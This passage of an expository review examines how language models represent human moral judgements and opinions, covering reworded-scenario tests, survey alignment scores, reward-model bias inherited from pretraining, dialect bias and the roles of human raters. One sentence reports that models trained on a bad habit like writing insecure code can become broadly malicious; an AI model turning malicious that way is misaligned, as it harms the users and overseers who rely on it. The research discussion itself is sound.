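| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Closed the lift before an elderly neighbour → mosquito could get in | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

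On average, rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Meta's Llama 3.1, at 1.18 points, and Centaur, at 1.25, came somewhat closer to the human figure. The models' correlations with people's average ratings fell from almost perfect to between 0.46 and 0.64.

Centaur's result is especially relevant to whether more human data would fix the problem. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments so that it would imitate people. On the reworded scenarios, Centaur performed about as well as the ordinary Llama model.

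Some of the revised scenarios are absurd, such as helping a neighbour "paint his dog" or rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people generally disagreed more about the revised versions than about the originals. Schröder and colleagues also wrote the revisions to expose a weakness they expected, so the results do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. But the difference between wrongful and rightful convictions is a meaningful one, and a model that overlooks it has matched the usual answer without taking account of the reason for it.

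All four models are also old by now. Schröder and colleagues argue that the failures occur because models generalise to similar wording and not to similar meaning. Newer evidence, from a different kind of test, gives some reason to doubt that this limitation will persist as models improve.

### Newer models and charitable readings

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) studied how models explain other people's behaviour. In their main scenario, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer keeps quiet or reports it within the clinic, to the authorities or to the press. Simulated respondents, whose personas matched the makeup of an earlier human sample, rated how much he was motivated by duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm his colleague.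 Wu and Shi ran 200 respondents for each version on Google's Gemma 4 12B and on four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

The models reproduced the general pattern of human ratings. For example, both people and Gemma rated Dr Bauer's wish to harm highest when he went to the press. But when he reported the fraud, the Claude models rated his concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did on a six-point scale, and his wish to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. The models didn't always rate him more favourably than people did. When he stayed silent, Gemma rated him lower on every motive, including duty and concern for others.

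In a second scenario, respondents explained a whistleblower's motives in their own words. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1 per cent of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added one sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, between 55 and 93 per cent of Gemma's answers mentioned such a motive. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, the share was 7 per cent or below. Gemma therefore did respond to a small change in meaning, at least when the new sentence spelled out a reason for malice, but without such a reason it mentioned malice less often than people did.

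A model that is supposed to describe how people judge each other has to reproduce their cynicism about whistleblowers, even if that cynicism is excessive. Otherwise, someone who asks an assistant how colleagues will take his complaint about a manager could get too rosy an answer.

Post-training might also make a model omit a darker motive that it represents internally. To check, Wu and Shi trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents a concept. They put the probe readings and Gemma's ratings on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state a motive outright and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic, the probe reading for the wish to harm was 0.10 and Gemma's rating was −0.02, a difference too small to suggest that the ratings left out much. For duty,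 the probe reading was 0.69 and the rating 1.18; for concern for others, they were 0.05 and 0.79. Gemma apparently represented little malice, and its ratings overstated virtue.

The probe for self-interest is less convincing. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer was competing with his colleague for a job, Gemma's rating of his self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The probe therefore missed something that affected the rating, and may have missed it in the original scenario too. Wu and Shi could not probe the Claude models, so the evidence for the explanation comes only from Gemma.

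### What more information about a person adds

A backstory of ten facts fits thousands of people, so models unsurprisingly struggle to tell those people apart. A richer description should help. Schröder and colleagues cite a study of simulated users for recommendation systems, in which a model's recommendations became accurate only when the prompt contained a lot of information about the user.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a model could work out individuals' values from casual conversation. Twenty volunteers in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' own networks, chatted over several weeks with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend. They sent it an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in a standard 57-question survey of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A model then answered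 the same survey on each volunteer's behalf, using only the chats.

The model gave the volunteer's exact answer 30 per cent of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64 per cent of the time. Random answers would be exactly right about 17 per cent of the time and within a point at most 50 per cent of the time. But even these figures overstate how well the model distinguished one volunteer from another. On the freedom to develop one's own ideas, it came within a point 75 per cent of the time, which Yun and colleagues count as high alignment. Yet their chance-corrected measure of agreement, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.01 for this value. Most of the volunteers probably rated it highly, so a model could score well by guessing high for everybody. Across all 19 values, the chance-corrected measure averages about 0.25.

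Some of the model's mistakes looked obvious to the volunteers. One gave caring for nature the top score of 6, but the model gave it a 2, although he had talked about meditation and expected the model to connect the two. Another gave national security a 5, and the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. A third found that the model had cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about wealth. The model did especially badly with values that people hadn't mentioned, because it treated them as unimportant, and people seldom tell a friend that they want their country to be stable. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a model learns values from a corpus of text.

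The month of chats also added little to the survey. Yun and colleagues had a model answer questions about wealth, community and personal matters as each volunteer would. The volunteers then rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing how the researchers had produced it. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers based on the chats scored 77, and those based only on the volunteer's 19 survey scores got 73. With only twenty people, a four-point gap is weak evidence that the chats helped. Answers based on random values scored 51, presumably because they contained agreeable generalities that sound a bit like anyone.

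A volunteer's survey answers are not a perfect standard either. In a blind comparison, five of the twenty volunteers preferred the model's profile of their values to the one from their survey, and some realised they had misread questions. But the volunteer whom the model had marked down on national security began to doubt his own answer after reading its fluent explanation. If researchers check a model's account of someone's values by asking that person whether it sounds right, they risk measuring how persuasive the account is. It is safer to collect the person's answers first, as Yun and colleagues did, and score the model against those.

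### Whether human values vary in only a few ways

A coarse picture might be good enough if human values are simpler than they look. Yun and colleagues' study hints that they are, since nineteen survey scores were enough to produce answers that people recognised as their own. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that values can be learned only because they are simple in this sense. It suggests that evolution could steer behaviour only through a few narrow channels in the brain, so human motivation depends on a small number of quantities, or dimensions. People's inconsistencies would then be a side effect of compressing values into so few dimensions.

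The post supports the argument with a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns machines that learn a task by watching an expert. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert roughly pursues a reward made up of k known features, each with an unknown weight. In driving, the features might include staying in lane and keeping clear of pedestrians. They prove that the machine will very probably do almost as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

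m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

where ε is the permitted shortfall in total reward, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. The post uses 0.1 for ε and 0.05 for δ, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

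The post concludes that we are doomed if learning values takes at least 20 billion examples, but that learning them may be feasible if they have few dimensions. Its author says they are confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

That caution is justified. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations is enough, not that a learner needs so many, so the formula can't show that complex values are unlearnable. The post also describes an ε of 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 per cent, but ε is an absolute amount of total reward. With γ at 0.99, that total can be as high as 100, so 0.1 is only 0.1 per cent of the maximum. With a tolerance of 10 per cent of the maximum, the 21 billion demonstrations fall to about 2.1 million, and the figure for ten dimensions to about 12,000. Moving from 1,000 dimensions to ten still cuts the number by a factor of about 177, so the formula supports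 the claim that fewer dimensions make learning easier.

It doesn't support much more than that. The formula assumes that the learner already knows the features and only has to find their weights, but much of the difficulty in learning values is recognising what counts as cruelty or neglect in a new case. Abbeel and Ng also stress that their method can match an expert's performance without recovering the expert's real reward. The demonstrations come from only one expert. If people weigh ten features differently, a developer needs ten weights for each person or group, and an average of those weights may describe nobody, as in Town B.

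The post also cites findings about language models. In one, four components of the change that preference training made inside a model reproduced nearly all of the training's effect. This may reveal more about the training data than about humanity, since comparisons from a narrow panel of raters would also produce a simple pattern. A commenter added that models which learn one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can become broadly malicious, and that one or a few internal directions (patterns of activity that researchers can turn up or down) often control this. The commenter reasoned that if one direction governs good and evil, a model's understanding of morality must take up very little space.

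Another commenter objected that such a direction only marks how good something is by a standard the model has already learned. Models probably have a single direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The first commenter largely agreed and said the content of "good" must lie in the many connections attached to the direction. He still expected fewer than ten factors to explain most of the variation in how people rank actions.

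The objection is right about learning values from nothing, but it is weaker for a language model, which has already learned a lot about what people call good. The post proposes testing its claim by adding comparisons between value-laden options until they stop improving predictions of people's choices. With about ten dimensions, it predicts that the gains will tail off after roughly 150 comparisons. The test would be more informative if researchers ran it on individuals from several countries and included unfamiliar cases.

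Testing models on familiar cases would make values look simpler than they are. In Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios, whether an act is good or bad alone accounts for about 98 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. All four models reproduced this division, although GPT-4o-mini rated giving an old man a shave as bad.

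## Measuring whose opinions a model expresses and where they come from

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice do not tell it whose views to give, so they get its default opinion. To find out whose opinion that is, researchers ask the model survey questions without assigning it an identity, then look for the groups whose answers are closest to the model's. The method takes little work and produces a score for every group surveyed. But the scores are easy to misread, and researchers cannot tell from them whether an opinion came from the training text or from the raters.

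### From a survey question to a score

A researcher takes a multiple-choice question that a polling organisation has already asked thousands of people and gives it to the model with the same options. If the developer makes the model's probabilities available, the researcher records the probability that the model continues with each option's letter and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Otherwise, the researcher asks the question many times and counts the answers. Either method gives a distribution over the options, which the researcher compares with the distribution for each group of respondents.

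OpinionQA, the best-known test of this kind, measures the gap with the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other, where moving everybody by one option counts as 1. It suits options with a natural order, because a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" costs less than a move from "agree" to "strongly disagree". With N options the distance, W, is at most N − 1, so the score for one question is

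1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average across questions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, generalises the formula to other measures of distance. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical, and 0 means that they are as far apart as possible.

Suppose 100 people respond to the statement "Grown children should look after ageing parents at home", and a researcher compares three models' responses with theirs. All figures except the scores are percentages.

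| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | |
| A model that leans the other way | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0.77 |
| A model that always agrees | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| A model that picks at random | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.83 |

W is the sum of the gaps between the model's and the group's running totals, adding the shares from left to right. For the model that leans the other way, the totals are 10, 40 and 80, against 40, 70 and 90 for the group. The gaps are 30, 30 and 10 points, so W is 0.70. Dividing by 3 gives 0.23, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.77.

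The model that picks at random gets the highest score, even though its answers reflect no opinion about ageing parents. The model that always agrees gives the group's median answer but gets the lowest score, because it leaves out the disagreement. A high score can therefore mean either that a model has learned how a group divides or that its answers barely depend on the question.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. If a second group split 30, 25, 25 and 20, the random model would score 0.95 with that group and 0.83 with the first. It would seem to represent the second group better, but only because that group's answers are spread almost evenly, as random answers are. Reports of such scores should include the score for random answers.

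### What the first tests found

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which uses questions from Pew Research's American Trends Panel, a series of US opinion surveys, to compare models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch between the models and the US population was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Older and widowed people were among the groups whose opinions the models reflected worst.

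They also compared base models with models trained on human feedback. The base models came closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics, while the post-trained models had moved towards liberal, well-educated and well-off respondents. Post-training also narrowed the answers. One of OpenAI's post-trained models gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 per cent, which no sizeable group of Americans would have matched. One would expect this if reinforcement learning turns a majority among raters into near unanimity. The narrowing also complicates the comparison, because a model that settles on one answer loses points on this score even if that answer is the group's median.

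Later in 2023, Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, drew on Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, which has covered more than a hundred countries. They measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "strongly disagree" count as equally far from "strongly agree".

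By default, the tested model answered most like people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from another country, it gave answers closer to that country's, but sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

### Where models stood in 2026

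The models in those two studies are long obsolete. In June 2026, The Economist gave the World Values Survey questionnaire to 25 leading models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. The questionnaire includes the statement that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The Economist placed the models on the survey's "cultural map", according to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an Italian news report on the results.

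The map's horizontal axis runs from societies that put economic and physical security first, on the left, to those that put more weight on tolerance, civil rights and the environment, on the right. The vertical axis runs from religious and family tradition at the bottom to secular values at the top. Catholic European countries such as Italy sit near the middle, Protestant ones to the right, and Muslim countries mostly at the lower left. Every model but one landed in the right half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash landed further right than Sweden, the rightmost country. No model came near the values of Latin American or African countries, so someone like Mona, the hypothetical Egyptian woman caring for her father, gets default answers closer to a northern European's than to her neighbours'.

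In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also measured how varied a model's answers are, which an average position on two axes can't show. They scored about 95,000 respondents from the survey's 2017–2022 wave on ten values from a standard psychological theory, including power, tradition and self-direction. A clustering algorithm then sorted the respondents into five types, from the "Curious Idealist", the largest at 37 per cent, to the "Dynamic Challenger", the smallest at about 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then put 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios to each of 106 models and scored the answers on the same ten values.

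Most models were further from even the nearest country than any two countries were from each other, the greatest distance between two countries' value distributions being 0.484. About 92 per cent of the squared gap came from a difference in averages rather than in spread. The answers of 11 of the 21 representative models also varied less than those of the least varied national population.

The finding on uniformity comes from an uneven comparison, because each national figure describes thousands of different people while each model figure describes one system answering repeatedly. Differences in how people and models use answer scales could also explain some of the gap in averages. Matching the models to the five types adds little information, because a model outside the human range can be nearest to a type without being much like it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was nearest to the Dynamic Challenger,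 whose members value excitement and power, while Claude Opus 4.6 was nearest to the Conventional Authority, whose members care very little for excitement.

Surveys also don't show what a model does in ordinary use, which Anthropic has tried to measure directly. *Values in the Wild* (2025) catalogued 3,307 values that Claude expressed in real conversations, most of them related to competent and supportive help. *Claude's values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, grouped these into 339 broader values. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in 309,815 conversations involving subjective tasks, sampled in equal shares from three models and 20 languages.

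Values that tend to appear together formed four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. After the researchers controlled for task, topic and the values users expressed, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could form different impressions of its quality.

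The differences between models were consistent but small. On the axis from deference to caution, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 per cent of the time. The four axes together account for only 15 per cent of the variation. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* also stresses this limit.

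Claude was also labelling its own behaviour, so any blind spot it has about its values would affect both the conversations and the labels. The axes match what users and Anthropic's staff had already noticed about the models, which is some reassurance. But the study did not compare Claude with any human population, and its axes describe manner more than moral position, since a warm answer and a rigorous one could both recommend the nursing home. Anthropic says it doesn't know which properties of the training data cause the differences between languages, or how many of those differences are desirable.

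### When the answer depends on the format

Testing a model with survey questions assumes that it has opinions to measure. Röttger and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2024 using the Political Compass Test, an online quiz. Many earlier papers had given models this quiz and forced them to pick one of its options. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when free to respond in other ways, that the answers depended on how the models were forced to choose, and that paraphrasing a statement could change them. Open-ended questions, which are closer to what users ask, produced different answers again.

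*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested claims about cultural alignment. It found that how closely a model appeared to match a culture depended on how the questions were presented. A match on some issues poorly predicted a match on others, and prompts asking for a particular culture's view had erratic effects. A developer that found its model "closest to Japan" on ten questions about work would have little basis for expecting the same match on questions about family.

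A model may also favour whichever option comes first. The usual remedy is to ask the question with the options in every order and average the results. If the bias is strong, the average will be close to 25 per cent for each of four options, like the random model in the earlier table, which scored 0.83. Averaging removes the bias, but the result may not reflect any opinion.

Forcing a model to choose between two values hides any indifference between them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' stated values with their choices in dilemmas. They measured stated values by asking each model to choose between two values at a time from a list of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy, and measured the values behind its choices by giving it 3,000 concrete dilemmas. They then ranked the 16 values by each method and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

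When models could also reply "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, they did so 48 to 100 per cent of the time. Mahajan and colleagues excluded those replies and ranked the values by the remaining choices, which made the stated rankings better predictors of the choices in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because few clear choices remained for ranking the values.

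A correlation over only 16 values is a rough measure, since two unrelated rankings would often reach 0.2 or 0.3 by chance. But the pattern across models suggests that forced answers mix a few firm priorities with many arbitrary ones. Giving the models their own stated rankings to follow did not reliably help, and it systematically made the Claude models less consistent.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks prominent people, companies and countries by making models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose between two at a time, over thousands of pairs. Suppose a model would call two countries equal if allowed to, but picks one of them 55 per cent of the time when forced to choose. After 10,000 trials, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the preference is statistically significant but very weak. More trials would make the ranking more precise, but the preference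 would be just as weak.

Zhang and colleagues accept that models' answers vary, but argue that they vary around a stable centre. As part of their evidence, they had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict the emoji in a tweet. Over five identical runs, each model gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions, while its answers to mathematical problems hardly varied. Predicting an emoji is subjective, but it has little to do with values. Their large survey is better evidence of a stable centre, because it averages each model's answers over many scenarios.

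The same model can also answer differently in different languages, according to a study in Nature described by Mediafax, a Romanian news agency. For countries with little press freedom, the answers tended to be closer to the government's position. A single "opinion of the model" on those subjects would be an average across languages, and no user receives that average.

These criticisms mainly weaken precise claims, such as which country a model is closest to, how it ranks two politicians, or whether it has a consistent ideology. They do much less to weaken the finding that models generally lean towards secular and tolerant positions. Arbitrary answers would push models towards the middle of the cultural map, so they can't explain why 24 models from American, Chinese and French companies all ended up on the same side. The separate studies reviewed in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025)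 similarly found that models expressed the values of Western populations more than those of any other.

Models could also share a lean because they all tend to give socially desirable answers, and Mahajan and colleagues cite evidence that models, like people, do this in surveys. But someone would still have had to teach the models that these particular answers are the desirable ones. It is less certain how strongly models lean in conversation. Mediafax reports that when The Washington Post questioned chatbots about politics in 2026, OpenAI's models most often took positions close to the Democratic Party's, while Claude and Gemini gave more balanced answers that set out several perspectives.

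### Changing the text, and changing the developer

The shift that Santurkar and colleagues found between base and post-trained models is the most obvious evidence that raters matter, but it also includes the effects of sample answers and of the developer's own rules for sensitive subjects.

Talkie, which was trained on writing published before 1931, was the only model outside the right half of The Economist's map. Its answers were more conservative and less secular than those of the other models, though still less traditional than those of people in Latin America or Africa. This suggests that training text affects a model's answers, and Mediafax treats it as proof that changing the text can change them considerably.

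That reading is plausible, since people wrote very differently about women, religion and work a century ago. But Talkie is only one model, and it presumably learned from far less text than the other models. It may therefore be worse at interpreting modern survey questions, and confused answers would also move it towards the middle of the map. Its position would be more informative if someone trained a second model on the same amount of recent text, gave both the same post-training, and compared them.

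Chinese models offer a different comparison because their developers work under different laws and have different staff and probably different raters. The models avoid or limit answers about Taiwanese independence and the Tiananmen Square killings. On civil rights, same-sex marriage and gun control, many still give answers that people would call progressive, according to Mediafax. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* likewise concludes that American values persist in Chinese models.

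A developer can thus override a model's defaults on the subjects it cares most about and leave the rest alone. The similarities between Chinese and American models could come from overlapping web text, since so much of it is in English. They could equally come from Chinese developers training on American models' answers, which would pass on the effects of the American companies' post-training. Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations.

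### Same ratings, different base models

A cleaner approach is to hold the ratings fixed and change only the model that learns from them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) did this with reward models built from different language models. If the ratings alone determined a reward model's preferences, two models trained on the same ratings would have the same preferences. Any difference must come from the starting models or from how they respond to training.

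Christian and colleagues first examined ten leading reward models that anyone can download, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. This avoids the usual problems of option order and refusals, because the questions list no options and a reward model only scores answers.

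To summarize thousands of scores, the study used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, while "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just how common the words are.

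The difference was of medium size, and both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The same preference was already present in the language models underneath. Christian and colleagues checked how likely Gemma and Llama were to produce each word, both in their instruction-tuned versions (trained to follow requests) and in their base versions, and found the same split in both. They also worked out what reward would turn one model into the other. As in DPO, the score comes from a ratio of probabilities:

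log(p_Llama / p_Gemma)

On its own, this formula can give large scores to meaningless fragments that neither model is likely to write. A fragment with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama scores 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the score by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the fragment's score almost to zero. A word with a probability of 0.5 in Gemma and 0.1 in Llama still gets 0.3 × log(0.2), or about −0.48.

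With this correction, the word that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model was "Freedom", and the real word at the other end of the ranking was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with size. At least in these two families, increasing size alone does not make models converge on the same values.

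Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the same comparisons, in the same amounts and with the same settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the two models' scores became more alike early in training. The Gemma version's scores rose for words such as "choice", and the Llama version's rose for words such as "families". The scores stopped converging about a third of the way through training. The raters' choices had changed both models, but some of the difference between their starting points remained.

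Using portions of a second dataset, Christian and colleagues found that more data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, but that closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The choice of dataset made little difference. The narrowing weakens the claim that values from pretraining are permanent, since large developers can collect far more than 100,000 comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2.

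In two other cases, however, differences between reward models persisted. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen preferred communion even more strongly than Gemma's did, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the others. Another team's pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. This second result is weaker evidence about ordinary training because the team used a method designed to preserve abilities of the original language model, which may also have preserved its values.

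The title slightly overstates what the training experiment shows. The new reward models started from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, which Google and Meta had already post-trained, so some of what the reward models inherited may have come from earlier raters. The matching split in the base versions is good evidence that pretraining contributed, but it doesn't show how much.

The experiment also tests only one contrast between values, uses models far smaller than the leading assistants, and looks mostly at single words. It doesn't show whether the preference carries over to full answers, which still needs testing. If it does, when a man asks whether to move his father into a care home, one model might emphasize his freedom to choose and another might emphasize family ties. Still, a new rater panel will not have the same effect on every base model, so developers have to measure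 the result on the model they will release.

### The opinions that reward models favour

Elle's audit applied the survey method to seven open reward models released in 2023. For each question in OpinionQA with ordered options, 493 in all, Elle had a reward model score every option as an answer and converted the scores into shares:

share of option = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all options

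This is the probability that a rater would pick that answer over the others, under the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to several options. It can differ from the share of people who hold the opinion, because a rater might prefer a mild answer for being polite or for sounding like something an assistant ought to say.

Elle's results depended far more on the choice of reward model than on the group it was compared with. On a second dataset, PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. Still, the reward models had broadly similar rankings of which groups they matched better and worse. On OpinionQA, the correlation between these rankings averaged 0.67 overall, but it was 0.91 for income groups and only 0.05 for US citizenship. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, and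 did worst with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes. Adding instructions to answer from a group's point of view did not remove the differences.

This seems to contradict Santurkar and colleagues, who found that post-training moved models' opinions towards those of educated liberals. The scoring method may explain part of the conflict. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores produces a nearly even distribution, which best matches the groups whose members are most divided. People at each political extreme tend to agree with one another, so they would get low scores whichever way the reward model leaned. That would also explain why reward models with different origins ranked the groups in much the same order.

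Elle's rankings are therefore weak evidence that raters, or anyone else, favoured Southerners. A better check would compare each group's score with the score that random answers would get, and then look at which option the reward model ranks first. The wide spread between reward models is more useful, because it means that a developer who downloads a ready-made one is also choosing a set of opinions. The accuracy figures that developers usually use to compare reward models would not show those opinions.

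### A bias that preference training left alone

Some attitudes appear only in how a model treats people, not in its survey answers. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on human preferences changes a model's hidden attitudes to speakers of African American English.

They used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. The model read a sentence such as "He says" followed by the tweet, and then "He is". Barnhart and colleagues recorded how likely it was to continue with each of a list of personality traits. The association score for a trait is the average of

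log(p(trait after the African American version) / p(trait after the standard version))

so a positive score links the trait to African American English. They did the same for occupations. To measure open bias, they replaced the tweets with words such as "Black" and "White".

Before any preference training, Meta's Llama 3 8B linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to African American English and neutral ones to standard English. In tests using tweets that differed in meaning as well as dialect, it also linked African American English to less prestigious jobs. Barnhart and colleagues then trained the model on Anthropic's public preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, using three different methods, including DPO. The model's open biases changed, but its hidden associations with dialect kept the same pattern under all three methods. The pattern also persisted with longer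 training and with two other preference datasets. A second base model, Mistral, began with a different pattern and kept it after training.

The effect of DPO also depended on whether the model had been fine-tuned first. After DPO alone, the trait scores for Llama 3 rose by an average of 0.175, which raises a trait's likelihood after the African American version, relative to the standard one, by about 19 per cent. When Barnhart and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 100,000 sample answers, as developers usually do, the rise was only 0.053, or about 5 per cent. Neither rise means that the bias shrank or grew, because if the scores for "brilliant" and "lazy" go up by the same amount, the model still distinguishes between the traits exactly as before.

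These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and they had much less post-training than a commercial assistant gets. Meta's instruction-tuned versions, which had far more post-training, did differ from their base models, but Barnhart and colleagues judged that these versions had acquired new biases in the process. The results fit Christian and colleagues' finding that a model's starting point still affects it after training on a moderate amount of preference data.

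The comparisons gave raters no chance to correct dialect bias, so these results don't show that raters are unable to correct it. A rater sees one user's message and two answers to it, and can't tell that the same message in another dialect would have produced a less respectful pair. Barnhart and colleagues also translated the comparisons into African American English, but the translated set still didn't contrast the dialects. To train the bias out through ratings, a developer would have to show raters how the model answers the same request in both dialects and ask whether the difference is fair.

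## Choosing raters: their role, their number and who they are

A developer that wants ratings to correct a model's leanings needs raters whose judgement it has some reason to follow. The developer may want them for any of three main roles, which Coyne calls extension, evidence and authority, and each role needs a different panel.

### What raters are for

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, so a good rater judges as the designers would. The designers can reasonably drop a rater who often disagrees with them.

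When raters are used as a source of evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a dementia drug, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members would find a joke about dementia offensive. To learn a community's opinion, the designers can ask a cross-section of its members or people who know its views unusually well.

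If raters have authority, their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken. Coyne thinks no single rater has this authority, but a random or representative group can acquire it if the company agrees to defer to the group. One objection is that the company still writes the questions and pays the raters. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them to decide. But a law usually protects such an agency from interference, whereas a company could drop its panel if it disliked a decision.

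The role also affects how the developer should word the task and check the results.

| Role | Who should rate | A question that fits | How to check the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own ratings |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | See whether raters agree with each other |
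| Evidence about a community | A cross-section of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't use agreement as a test of quality |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the assistant be allowed to say this? | Don't use agreement as a test of quality |

Mixing these up can defeat the purpose of the panel. A developer that recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes everyone who disagrees with its own staff discards the information it paid for. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean applying company policy, personal judgement or community standards, and different raters may well have read it differently.

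Coyne recommends extension for matters of style, because no single tone is correct and the product belongs to the company. Coyne recommends evidence about facts for medication doses, and evidence about community standards for offensive song lyrics. Coyne recommends authority for deciding whether an assistant should say who won a disputed election. That question has a factual answer, but refusing to answer it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This last recommendation is the most debatable, because a representative panel could vote to have the assistant withhold the truth.

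The roles also differ in who takes the blame. Under extension, the company is plainly responsible for what its model does. Under evidence or authority, it can say it deferred to experts or to the public. Coyne warns that a company might claim to defer while still controlling the outcome through how it chooses and instructs the raters.

### The panels behind InstructGPT and Claude

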